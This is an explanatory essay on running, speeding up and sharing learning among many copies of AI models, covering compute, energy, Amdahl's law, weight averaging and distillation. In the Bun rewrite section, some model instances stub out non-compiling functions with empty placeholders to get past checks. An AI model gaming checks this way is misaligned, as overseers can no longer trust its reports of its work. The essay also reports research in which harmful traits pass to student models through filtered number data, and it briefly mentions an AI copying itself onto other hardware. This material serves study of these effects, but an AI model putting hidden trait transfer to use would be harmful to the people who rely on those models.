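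Long reasoning mostly reduces how much each instance gets done. At 50 tokens per second, a model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning takes 200 seconds before it answers. Very long texts also raise the computation per token above two operations per weight, because the model compares each new token with the earlier ones. After these corrections, 100,000 instances is still a reasonable order-of-magnitude estimate for the machines behind one training run of this size, though a developer with more hardware could run more.

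### Karnofsky's several hundred million copies

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that whoever created the first human-level AI system could use the computing power it took to create it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. The budget in the example above would run about 28,500 instances for a year. If "several hundred million" means 300 million, his estimate is about 10,000 times larger.

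Since the number of weights cancels out, the difference must come mainly from the amount of training. At 50 tokens per second, 300 million copies would produce about 470,000 trillion tokens in a year. The same amount of computation could train a model on about 160,000 trillion tokens, compared with 15 trillion in the example. Karnofsky drew on the forecasts of his colleague Ajeya Cotra, who estimated the training needs of future AI from comparisons with the human brain and with evolution. In some of her scenarios, a model must work on a task for a long time before it gets any feedback, which makes training very long compared with ordinary use. Karnofsky's figure is therefore for a hypothetical future system, while the smaller figure is for the kind of model that companies have already trained.

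Larger training runs may not quickly raise the number of copies to hundreds of millions. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing for the largest runs has grown about fourfold per year over the last decade. At that rate, it would be 10,000 times greater in less than seven years. But developers usually use part of any increase to train a larger model, and only longer training raises the number of copies. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) recommends increasing weights and training tokens in equal proportion. Under that rule, 10,000 times the computing gives 100 times the tokens, and about 2.9 million copies could run for a year. Reinforcement learning could raise this number, since it adds computing without adding weights, but reaching hundreds of millions would require a large change in how developers train models.

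### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026, OpenAI used thousands of instances to work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long asked whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, where the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time. The question is one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize.

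According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium problems on 1 September. An agent here is an instance that a program connects to tools and runs through many steps. On the Navier–Stokes problem, some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth and others looked for a counterexample. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems, gave them this solution, and used its coding system, Codex, to pass the most useful ideas between groups. The successful group had on the order of 10,000 agents running at once and found its proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, spent a further 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language in which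 a computer can check every logical step.

The Navier–Stokes agents produced about 130 billion tokens. If 10,000 of them ran for the full 88 hours, each averaged about 41 tokens per second, close to the 50 assumed above. Together they would have worked 880,000 hours, the same total as 440 people working 2,000 hours each. An hour of an agent's work doesn't equal a fixed number of human hours, but no institute could assign hundreds of mathematicians who already knew the subject to one problem overnight.

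The run was expensive by the standards of mathematics. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Willison (2026), a blogger on language models, calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, $50 per million tokens, Navier–Stokes alone would cost $6.5 million. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) cites an outside guess that OpenAI's own computing cost was nearer $1 million.

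At $50 per million tokens, an instance that produces 50 tokens per second costs $9 an hour, or about $79,000 a year if it runs continuously. Running the 104,000 instances from the earlier example for 100 days would cost about $2.25 billion. These are customer prices, so a company running its own model on its own chips would pay less.

Outside experts have checked only part of the Navier–Stokes result, which covers the versions of the problem in which an outside force drives the fluid. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that the Clay Institute said on 11 September that the problem "has apparently been settled", but that independent review of the 166-page written proof was incomplete when they wrote later that month. The Lean version provides strong evidence, but Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* explains that Lean confirms that the code proves the statement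 at the top of the file, and people still have to confirm that this statement is the real problem.

The Lean code also doesn't match the written proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* and found different estimates and arguments. For example, to control the size of one function, the written proof uses four extra derivatives of the input, while the code needs five because it sums a different series. They accept that the code shows the theorem is correct, but make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. OpenAI responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* in the Hindustan Times.

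In November, Lei and Ren (2026) completed a more readable account of OpenAI's construction, *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II*. They claim no original mathematics, and they explain the argument without refereeing OpenAI's text. On 20 November, Lo and Zhao (2026) still called the result a "proposed resolution" in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*. Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger result of their own the same day, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The theorem is therefore probably right, but the written proof needs further review.

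Running more copies also adds to the work of checking their output. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of commercially available coding agents a scope, ranging from a narrow topic to a whole field, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks, the agents produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs that the researchers estimate would take them months to review. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but they could not vouch for the rest.

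Large numbers are also not always needed. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a result on the Riemann zeta function that Anthropic announced in August 2026. To produce it, a model coordinated about sixty other agents and wrote about 31 million tokens. The Navier–Stokes run used roughly 4,000 times as many.

### How fast the cost is falling

Genewein and colleagues estimate that, each year, better hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given task to about a third. Together, these gains cut the cost of a fixed AI workload to a quarter or less each year. If the cost fell to exactly a quarter each year, a run that cost $6.5 million in 2026 would cost about $6,300 in 2031.

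Companies' spending on hardware is also growing about 2.5-fold per year. Multiplying all three factors gives about 11, which the report rounds down to 10. Ten years of growth at that rate would multiply the available computing, adjusted for better algorithms, by 10 billion. Companies could then run more instances than there are people for each instance they can run today.

That number is an extrapolation, and the report gives reasons why the real one could be much lower. More advanced models may need far more computing power per instance, and companies may use much of the new capacity for research instead of serving models. Spending also cannot grow 2.5-fold every year indefinitely. The fall in the cost of a fixed workload is easier to believe because it doesn't depend on ever larger investment.

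Shulman and Bostrom argue that as long as a digital mind earns more than its hardware costs, someone has a reason to build more hardware and run another copy. The number of copies could then grow exponentially until something else became scarce, and competition could push wages down towards the cost of running a machine. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) warns that mass-produced minds would cause problems for institutions that give each individual a vote or a payment, such as elections and universal basic incomes.

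### Energy per brain and per instance

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and the whole body on about 100. An H100 chip can draw 700 watts, or about 1,400 with its share of the server, network and cooling. At that rate, the 26,000 chips in the example would draw about 36 megawatts, or about 350 watts for each of the 104,000 instances. If lower efficiency reduced the number of instances to 26,000, each would use about 1,400 watts.

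| | Power | Number of brains on the same power |
|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 20 W | 1 |
| Human body | 100 W | 5 |
| One instance in the example | 350–1,400 W | 18–70 |
| All the chips in the example | 36 MW | 1.8 million |
| Data centre of one gigawatt | 1,000 MW | 50 million |

At these rates, a one-gigawatt data centre, a size companies are now investing in, could run between 700,000 and 2.9 million instances. Newer chips do more computing per watt, so the real number is probably higher. A brain clearly uses less power than an instance, but it is hard to say how much more efficient it is per unit of thinking, because an instance is much better than a person at some tasks and cannot do others.

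People also need energy for more than their brains. Including heating, transport and industry, worldwide energy use averages roughly 2,400 watts per person, and an AI instance already needs less than that. Similarly, Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to become much cheaper to support because housing and transport tend to cost more than their virtual equivalents.

Training an AI model takes far more energy than a human brain uses while growing up. A training run that draws 36 megawatts for 100 days uses about 86 gigawatt-hours. A brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first twenty years, so the training run uses about as much energy as 25,000 growing brains. Copies of the model don't need to be trained again, so if people run more than 25,000 instances, the energy used for learning per instance is lower than for a human brain.

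### Cells build their own hardware

A living cell copies its machinery along with its information. The bacterium *E. coli* can divide about every 20 minutes when food is plentiful. It can also grow, more slowly, on little more than sugar, water and simple salts, which it turns into new membranes, enzymes and the molecular machines that read its DNA. A fertilised human egg takes much longer to develop, but it also needs no factory. It uses materials from food to grow into a body with a brain of about 86 billion neurons.

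Cells also run into limits. If a single *E. coli* and all its descendants divided every 20 minutes for a day, there would be about 5 × 10²¹ cells, weighing nearly 5,000 tonnes. They run out of food or poison their surroundings long before that. But their raw materials are common, and every cell carries the equipment to use them.

Chips can't reproduce themselves as living cells do. A factory for the most advanced chips costs more than $10 billion and takes years to build, and each silicon wafer goes through hundreds of steps there over a period of months. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the leading AI chips, and three companies make nearly all of the fast memory that goes with them. A finished chip still needs a data centre, cooling and a power supply. An AI system that copied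 itself to another computer would take over existing hardware without adding to the world's supply of chips.

Digital minds can multiply very quickly while spare chips last, but after that their numbers can grow only as fast as industry supplies more chips.

### How fast could an industry of robots double?

If robots could do all the mining, manufacturing and construction, digital systems would gain something like a cell's ability to build its own hardware. The 1980 NASA study *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* outlined a 100-tonne factory on the Moon that would build a copy of itself in about a year.

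Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar reach a similar figure in *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025). They argue that if AI did all the mental work, robots and their factories could double about once a year using today's physical technology. At that rate, they would grow about 1,000-fold in ten years, whereas an economy growing at 3% a year takes about 23 years to double. Davidson and Hadshar expect very small machines eventually to replicate within days or weeks, partly by analogy with living things.

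Estimates of this kind compare what machines produce with what it takes to replace them. If an industry's machines can produce their own equivalent in a year, and all of the output goes into growth, the industry doubles in about eight months. If every new plant also takes three years to build, doubling takes about two years.

The largest uncertainty is how much of the supply chain has to grow. Robots that assemble other robots still need motors, metals, electricity and chips, and a shortage of any one of these would slow production. Chip factories are among the hardest parts to expand. Bacteria can copy themselves in minutes, but they do it with molecules that assemble in water at room temperature, so their speed gives little indication of how fast anyone could double a chip factory's output. No existing factory makes all of its own parts, so all the estimates rest on calculation. A doubling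 time of one year may be too short for an industry that has to make its own chips.

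## How much faster does digital hardware run than a brain?

The parts of a computer run millions of times faster than the parts of a brain. In a passage from *Superintelligence* reprinted by AI Impacts, Bostrom compares neurons, which fire at most about 200 times a second, with a 2-gigahertz microprocessor, whose clock ticks two billion times a second, or ten million times as often. Signals also travel faster in a computer. Axons, the fibres that connect nerve cells, carry signals at 120 metres per second or less, while processors can communicate by light, at 300 million metres per second.

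An AI system's advantage in thinking speed is much smaller than these ratios. A single instance writes text roughly ten times as fast as a person.

### Sequential steps and signal delays

A neuron that fires at most 200 times a second needs at least 5 milliseconds per firing. If each step of a computation has to wait for the result of the previous one, a chain of neurons can complete at most 200 steps in a second. Most neurons fire more slowly, and signals take time to travel, so Bostrom concludes that anything the brain does in under a second can't use much more than a hundred sequential steps, and perhaps only a few dozen. People can recognise an object in about half a second, so the brain must do it in a very short chain of steps, with huge numbers of neurons working at once.

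A computer can carry out billions of steps in a second, even when each step depends on the one before. This speed helps with problems that can't be split into parallel parts, such as long division, where each digit depends on the remainder from the previous one. Language models benefit less because, like brains, they do most of their work in parallel. The largest Llama 3 model passes each token through 126 layers in sequence, and each layer performs an enormous number of multiplications at once. For a longer chain of reasoning, the model has to write out intermediate steps as tokens, much as a person uses pen and paper.

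Slow signals also limit the size of a brain. Bostrom considers a system in which a signal must be able to travel between any two points and back within 10 milliseconds. That leaves 5 milliseconds each way, so the greatest possible distance is:

120 × 0.005 = 0.6 metres

The fastest axons carry signals at 120 metres per second, so a signal can travel at most 0.6 metres in 5 milliseconds. A sphere 0.6 metres across has a volume of π/6 × 0.6³, or about 0.11 cubic metres, and a human brain has about a hundredth of that volume. But thin fibres can be as slow as 1 metre per second, and at that speed a signal travels 5 millimetres in the same time.

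Larger brains may have evolved a way around this problem. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, notes that the volume of mammalian brains increased several thousandfold over evolution while the frequencies of their electrical rhythms hardly changed. The neuroscientists György Buzsáki, Nikos Logothetis and Wolf Singer have suggested that a small number of thick, fast axons make up for the longer distances that signals travel.

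The same 10 milliseconds would allow a system 1,500 kilometres across if signals travelled at the speed of light. Bostrom gives a volume of 6.1 × 10¹⁷ cubic metres, about the size of a dwarf planet. This corresponds to a diameter of about 1,050 kilometres and a signal speed 70% that of light, close to the speed in optical fibre. Present AI systems are far from this limit, and the time their chips spend waiting for data from memory matters much more.

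### Why a clock tick is not a thought

A clock tick and a neural firing represent different amounts of work. In one tick, a processor core does a few simple operations, such as adding two numbers. A neuron has more than a thousand connections on average and combines the signals arriving through them before it fires. Also, 200 firings per second is a peak rate. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) gives an average of only a few per second for neurons in the cortex. Using that average would raise Bostrom's ratio to several hundred million without making the computer think any faster.

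An AI model also needs many operations to produce each token. At two operations per weight, a trillion-weight model performs about 2 trillion. Smaller models, and models that use only some of their weights at a time, still need billions. At 50 tokens per second, each token takes 20 milliseconds, or 40 million ticks of a 2-gigahertz clock. A neuron at its peak rate could fire four times in that period.

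Faster hardware may not close this gap. Sotala observed in 2012 that computers were gaining power mainly by doing more operations at once, which helps little with a task whose steps must happen in order. But he also pointed out that a mind running only 10% faster than an otherwise equal rival gains more than a month of extra thinking time each year.

### Writing, speaking and reading

The agents in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run averaged about 41 tokens per second. An English token is about three quarters of a word, so an agent writing ordinary prose at that rate would produce about 1,800 words per minute.

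The average typist types 51 words per minute, according to The New York Times (2024). Zheng and Meister use 120 for an advanced typist and 160 for a narrator whom listeners can follow comfortably. Adults typically read English silently at around 240 words per minute.

| Activity | Words per minute |
|---|---|
| Average typist | 51 |
| Advanced typist | 120 |
| Narrator | 160 |
| Silent reader | about 240 |
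| One agent at 41 tokens per second | about 1,800 |

The agent writes about 11 times as fast as the narrator speaks and 15 times as fast as the advanced typist types. Much of its output may be reasoning that no user reads, so the advantage in finished text is often smaller.

Digital systems have a larger advantage in reading. A person who read 240 words per minute without stopping would need about 89,000 years to read 15 trillion tokens, which the machines in the earlier example processed in 100 days. But AI models need far more text than people do. Children learn to speak from a tiny fraction of that amount.

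### The estimate of 10 bits per second

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information per second. They count how many different actions a person could take in a given time and ignore variations that make no difference to the task. Ten bits correspond to about 1,000 possibilities. They told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that a typist could produce roughly that many different strings of letters in the next second.

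For typing, the calculation starts with 120 words per minute, or two words per second, at five characters per word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit:

2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits per second

How hard the typist strikes a key doesn't affect the text, so the method doesn't count it. By this method, an agent writing 1,800 words per minute produces about 150 bits per second.

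Slow fingers don't explain the human rate of about 10 bits per second, because people are similarly slow when they only have to memorise something. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and one record holder memorised the arrangement in about 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second. A memory champion who learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds reached about 18 bits per second. Other activities in Zheng and Meister's survey range from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects, so 10 is an order-of-magnitude estimate, not a fixed limit.

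The human senses take in far more information than affects behaviour. Zheng and Meister calculate that the light-sensitive cone cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second. They have no full explanation for this gap, or for why people can follow only one train of thought at a time. Meister told Scientific American that the gap would be smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel. Operators of AI systems can get something like this by running many instances at once.

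Critics mostly object to what the estimate leaves out. In *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (Case Western Reserve University, 2025), Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at the university, calls the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but thinks that counting unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates. Paradromics, a brain-implant company, calculates that describing basic posture takes about 465 bits per second, based on 14 groups of joints with 10 possible positions each, sampled 10 times a second. This assumes that the joint groups move independently and that every sample is new information. Real movements are much more predictable, so the true figure is probably lower, though it could still be well above 10 bits per second.

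Jiang accepts the low rate but notes that it doesn't count the fine adjustments that the hands, spinal cord and senses make. Someone turning a Rubik's cube, for example, makes many of these adjustments while choosing only a few moves per second. Jiang considers it an open empirical question whether the brain also contains a faster inner stream of plans or meanings. The figure of 10 bits per second is therefore a good guide to how quickly people make deliberate choices, but not to how much computation their brains do.

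### Lawrence's embodiment factor

In *Living Together*, Lawrence (2017) bases his case for the benefits of narrow bandwidth on the embodiment factor, computing power divided by communication bandwidth. For a desktop computer, he divides 10 billion operations per second by 1 billion bits per second to get a factor of 10. For a person, he divides 10¹⁸ operations per second, an estimate of the computing power needed to simulate a brain, by about 100 bits per second to get 10¹⁶.

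Both numbers are rough. With Zheng and Meister's estimate of 10 bits per second, the human factor would be 10¹⁷. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so its factor would be about 10,000 on a 100-gigabit link. People could still share a far smaller part of what they compute than the chip could.

Lawrence argues that this forces each person to maintain an independent model of the world, including other people, and to choose carefully what to communicate. He retells a scene that the playwright Beau Willimon described to him. Someone comes home, finds their partner sitting silently on the sofa, and goes to make her favourite hot drink. When she hears the kettle boil, she bursts into tears, because she realises her partner knows about her mother. The sound of the kettle carries almost no information, but it means a great deal to two people who understand each other well.

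The same pressure would favour useful abstractions, since a short rule that covers many cases is easier to pass on than the cases themselves. Lawrence presents his account of human thought as speculation, and it doesn't imply that machines with more bandwidth lack abstractions. Language models learn mostly from text, so they can pick up many of the abstractions that people developed to communicate through a narrow channel.

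### Half a million lines of code in 11 days

A software project from May 2026 shows how output speed affects the time needed to finish work. Bun is a widely used set of tools for building and running JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to translate its 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust, another programming language, in 11 days. Sumner (2026) explains in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that Zig left programmers to release memory by hand, which caused frequent bugs, while Rust prevents many such mistakes.

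Sumner spent about three hours discussing translation rules with the model, which wrote them up as a guide. He tested the process on three files before applying it to all 1,448. Up to 64 instances ran at once. For each piece of work, one instance wrote code, two looked for faults, and another applied the corrections. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that writing the code took about two days. None of it worked yet, and the instances had to fix about 16,000 errors before it would compile. Most of the remaining time went on getting it to pass Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks.

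The port needed close supervision, and Sumner monitored it for most of the 11 days. When something went wrong, he usually had the model change the process instead of correcting the code by hand. Early on, instances of the model interfered with each other's unfinished work in shared folders, so he banned the commands responsible. Later, when functions would not compile, some instances replaced them with empty placeholders, and he had to tighten the instructions for the reviewing instances. The finished port had 19 known faults that the old version did not, and all have since been fixed.

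Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, which makes the port about 33 times faster in calendar time. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and nobody tested his estimate by doing the work by hand. The port itself is easier to check, because Willison found the names of 563 Rust source files inside an installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which runs on Bun.

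Each instance was not especially fast. Three engineers working 2,000 hours each would have spent 6,000 hours. If 64 instances ran throughout, they spent:

64 × 24 × 11 = 16,896 hours

Based on Sumner's estimate, an hour of an instance's time achieved only about a third as much as an hour of an engineer's. The instances wrote 690 million tokens in total, but each averaged only about 11 per second because it also had to read code and wait for tests and slow disks. The port finished quickly because many instances worked in parallel around the clock.

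The task was also unusually suitable, because the old program specified what the new one had to do and the tests could show automatically whether it did. Most projects don't have a specification this complete.

### Amdahl's law and the steps that stay slow

Speeding up part of a job has a limited effect on the whole. The computer scientist Gene Amdahl gave the standard formula in 1967. If a fraction f of the work runs n times faster and the rest runs at the old speed, the whole job speeds up by:

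1 / ((1 − f) + f / n)

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 90 days of analysis and writing and 10 days of laboratory work. If AI does the analysis and writing 100 times faster, f is 0.9 and n is 100:

1 / (0.1 + 0.9 / 100) = 9.2

The project now takes 10.9 days, and 10 of them are laboratory work. Even an infinitely fast AI could make the project only 10 times faster than it was originally. If AI could speed up 99% of the work 100-fold, the project would run about 50 times faster, so reducing the share of work that AI can't speed up matters more than making the AI faster.

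Many steps depend on physical processes or on people. Cell cultures take time to grow, concrete takes time to harden, and a clinical trial may have to follow patients for a year. Sotala describes a scenario in which digital researchers design faster computers, run on them, and then design the next generation even sooner. He notes that the time it takes to build the computers could slow this cycle.

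Checking and approval also take time. Sumner merged the Rust code into Bun's main version on 14 May 2026, but Claude Code didn't start using it until 17 June. That gap of 34 days was three times as long as the port took.

Amdahl's formula assumes that the job stays the same. Sotala cites a reply by John Gustafson, who observed in 1988 that people with more computing power often take on larger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. An AI system might use extra analysis to get more from each experiment, or replace some experiments with simulations. Either would shrink the slow part, although researchers would still need real measurements to check the simulations.

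Genewein and colleagues expect tasks that still require humans to become economic bottlenecks, which would increase the pressure to automate them. Human approval is one of these tasks. If an AI system finishes its part of a job in an hour and then waits a day for a human review, dropping the review would save far more time than buying faster chips.

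## How does what one copy learns reach the others?

Copies of an AI model can pool what they learn by averaging the changes to their weights. People can't do this, because no two brains have matching connections, so they pass on knowledge through words and demonstrations. According to the abstract of Hinton's University of Bristol lecture, averaging is one of two huge advantages of digital models, and makes them "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information". Developers use averaging constantly during training, but rarely to share what copies learn after they are deployed.

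### Averaging weight changes

Hinton's argument starts with many copies of one model on different hardware. In an interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he explains that each copy receives different data and works out how to change its weights to absorb them. All the copies then change their weights by the average of these proposals, so each benefits from the others' experience. If n copies start with the same weights w, and copy i proposes the change Δᵢ, the new weights of every copy are:

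w + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / n

A training program normally calculates each change to the weights from the gradient, a list of how fast the error would rise as each weight increased. It multiplies the gradient by −η, where the learning rate η sets the size of the step.

Suppose a model estimates the price of a basket of fruit with two weights, one for the price of an apple and one for the price of a pear. Copy A trains on a basket with one apple that cost 3, and copy B on a basket with one pear that cost 4. If the program uses half the squared error and a learning rate of 0.5, the results are:

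| | Apple weight | Pear weight |
|---|---|---|
| Both copies at the start | 2 | 2 |
| Change proposed by A | +0.5 | 0 |
| Change proposed by B | 0 | +1 |
| Average change | +0.25 | +0.5 |
| Both copies afterwards | 2.25 | 2.5 |

Both copies now price both fruits better, although each trained on only one. Averaging also halved the change each copy had learned, since copy A alone would have reached 2.5 for apples. After ten rounds with the same baskets, the weights are 2.94 and 3.89, close to the correct prices.

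The average of the copies' gradients is also the gradient of their average error. One round of averaging therefore has the same result as training a single copy on all the copies' data at once, apart from rounding. Engineers rely on this to divide a training run among many machines, a method called data parallelism. Llama 3 processed up to 16 million tokens per round, so training on 15 trillion tokens took roughly a million rounds. Hinton says this kind of sharing is why chatbots such as GPT-4 can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

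### Trillions of bits and a spoken sentence

Hinton's figures for the advantage vary from talk to talk. In the interview quoted by CEOInterviews, he says copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits. *Geoffrey Hinton*, a page of notes, quotes him as saying a sentence carries a few hundred bits at most. At 300 bits, the ratio is about 3 billion. Stellar Moments' lecture summary, *Geoffrey Hinton AI and our future*, compares a billion bits with about 100, a ratio of 10 million.

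These ratios count every bit in the weight changes, including bits that carry little or no new knowledge. English text carries about 1 bit per character, or about 4 bits per token. If 1,000 copies each trained on a million tokens, all the text they processed would contain about 4 billion bits. With a trillion weights and 16 bits for each change, one full set of changes would take up 16 trillion bits. A common method of averaging would have each copy send about twice that, or 32 trillion bits, which is 8,000 times as many as the text contains.

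Averaging is still far faster than speech. Over a 100-gigabit link, 32 trillion bits take 320 seconds. A person communicating 10 bits per second would need 400 million seconds, or nearly 13 years, to pass on 4 billion bits. On this measure the copies are about a million times faster, reasonably close to Hinton's claim.

### Training across distant sites

Averaging after every step requires very fast connections. If a 100-day training run has about a million steps, each step takes about nine seconds, so an exchange lasting 320 seconds would leave the chips idle most of the time. Data centres avoid this by placing the chips close together and joining them with many faster links.

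Sites with slower connections can average less often. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind let each copy train alone for 500 steps before it exchanged weight changes with the others. Eight copies performed as well as a model trained in the ordinary way, with 500 times less communication. In the example above, 500 steps would take about 72 minutes, and the exchange would add about 7% to that time. The copies drift apart between exchanges, so the result is no longer mathematically the same as training on all the data at once, but the drift did little harm in these experiments.

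*Streaming DiLoCo* (2025) reduced the bandwidth needed further, to about a hundredth of the usual amount, while training models with billions of weights to a similar quality. Its training program shares the weights one part at a time while training continues, and encodes each change in 4 bits. The result suggests that much of the information in an ordinary exchange is redundant.

The company Prime Intellect has used such methods outside a single company's data centres. In 2024 it trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on machines on three continents. In 2025, for INTELLECT-2, it applied reinforcement learning to a model with 32 billion weights. Most of the contributing machines sent in the model's attempts at tasks, which are much smaller than weight changes, and a central group of chips calculated the updates. These projects show that training over the internet works, but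 both models were much smaller than the leading ones, so they don't show that it is practical at the largest scale.

### Merging models after separate training

Averaging two models requires the same architecture, because each weight needs a counterpart in the other model. The weights must also be closely related. Suppose the first unit in one network detects cats and the second detects dogs, while in another network the roles are reversed. Both networks work, but in their average each unit responds equally to cats and dogs, so the merged network can't tell them apart.

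Bostrom says that minds need a common format to swap memories. In a passage reprinted by AI Impacts, he imagines a billion copies of a program that synchronise their databases so that each knows what any of them learned in the previous hour. Copies share a format, but he notes that not every pair of machine intelligences could swap high-level knowledge so easily.

Researchers can sometimes average separately trained networks if they first reorder the units to match. In *Git Re-Basin* (2022), Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa did this with image-recognition networks, in some cases without losing accuracy. These networks were small and had identical architectures, and matching units is harder in large language models.

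Models fine-tuned from the same base are much easier to merge, because their units usually keep the same roles. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) subtracts the base model's weights from each fine-tuned model's weights to get a "task vector", then adds several of these vectors to the base:

w_merged = w_base + λ(τ₁ + τ₂)

Here τ₁ and τ₂ are the task vectors and λ sets how strongly to apply them. If one task raises a weight by 0.3 and the other lowers it by 0.3, the changes cancel and the merged model may do worse on both tasks. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav and colleagues, 2023) reduces such conflicts by dropping the smallest changes and, for each weight, keeping only changes in the dominant direction.

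Companies use merging in commercial models. Cohere's report *Command A* (2025) describes how its teams fine-tuned six versions of one model to specialise in subjects including code, mathematics and safety, then merged them. The teams could work independently, much like Hinton's copies learning from different data. But the merged model is often slightly worse at a subject than the specialist, so merging doesn't pass on everything each copy learned.

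### Distillation

Models with different architectures can learn from each other's outputs. In distillation, developers train a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" model. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean built on earlier work to compress the knowledge of a group of models into one that was easier to deploy. The process resembles human teaching because the student has to form its own connections instead of receiving the teacher's.

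A teacher model can offer more than its final answers. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the example of a model that classifies a picture as a dog and also estimates the probabilities of the other classes. Suppose the model's scores are 6 for dog, 3 for wolf and 0 for car. The usual formula for converting scores z into probabilities p is:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T, the temperature, is normally 1, which gives 95% for dog, 5% for wolf and 0.2% for car. Raising T to 3 changes these to 67%, 24% and 9%. The student can now learn from one picture that this dog looks much more like a wolf than like a car, which the label "dog" alone would not show.

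Hinton and colleagues trained a student model on images of handwritten digits that included no 3s. The student at first labelled too few test images as 3s, but once they corrected this general bias, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities that the teacher model gave to "3" when shown other digits.

*Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) argues mathematically that distilling a trained model can often take much less data and computing than learning from scratch. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported a practical example in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It fine-tuned a model with 32 billion weights on text written by its much larger R1 model, and the smaller model then solved 72.6% of the problems in a mathematics competition. The same base model solved 47% when DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning instead.

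A student model can learn only what the teacher's outputs show on the inputs that the developers choose. It gets even less information if it receives the teacher's text without the probabilities, as is common when the teacher belongs to another company. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande and colleagues, 2023) found that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers copied its style well enough to impress human raters, but hardly improved on tasks that the training examples did not cover well. DeepSeek's student models did better on a subject that their examples covered extensively.

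### Subliminal learning

Distillation can also transfer traits that do not appear in the text. Cloud and colleagues (2025) named this effect subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They removed any output that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers, then fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

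Harmful traits also passed through numbers. Cloud and colleagues generated numbers with a teacher model that other training had made broadly harmful. They removed numbers with negative associations, such as 666, and trained student models on the rest. The students still gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of ordinary questions, while students of normal teachers almost never did.

The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues explain this mathematically. Suppose the two start with the same weights and fine-tuning changes the teacher's by a small amount δ. The teacher's outputs then change by approximately Jδ, where J records how strongly each output responds to each weight. If the student takes one small training step with learning rate η to imitate these outputs, using the squared error, its weights change by:

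Δ = ηJᵀJδ

The overlap between the teacher's change δ and the student's change Δ is δ · Δ = η|Jδ|², which can't be negative. So the student never moves against the teacher's change, and usually moves partly along it, even if the text has nothing to do with the trait. If the student has a different base model, the same outputs depend on its weights in a different way, so imitation need not move it in the teacher's direction.

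Later experiments suggest that the effect is fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. For a table of 4,000 × 4,000 weights, LoRA at "rank" 8 trains two thin tables with 64,000 numbers in total, instead of 16 million. In tests on openly available models, traits passed most strongly at intermediate ranks. A preference for cats passed best at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64, while a preference for dolphins did not pass at any rank tested. No trait passed when the researchers trained all the weights.

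The student's instructions also had to match. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned the model Qwen with its standard opening instruction, which includes its name. At rank 32, the model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about its favourite animal, compared with 8.9% before training. Without the instruction, the figure was 12.9%. The learned change acted mainly when the model processed the word "Qwen".

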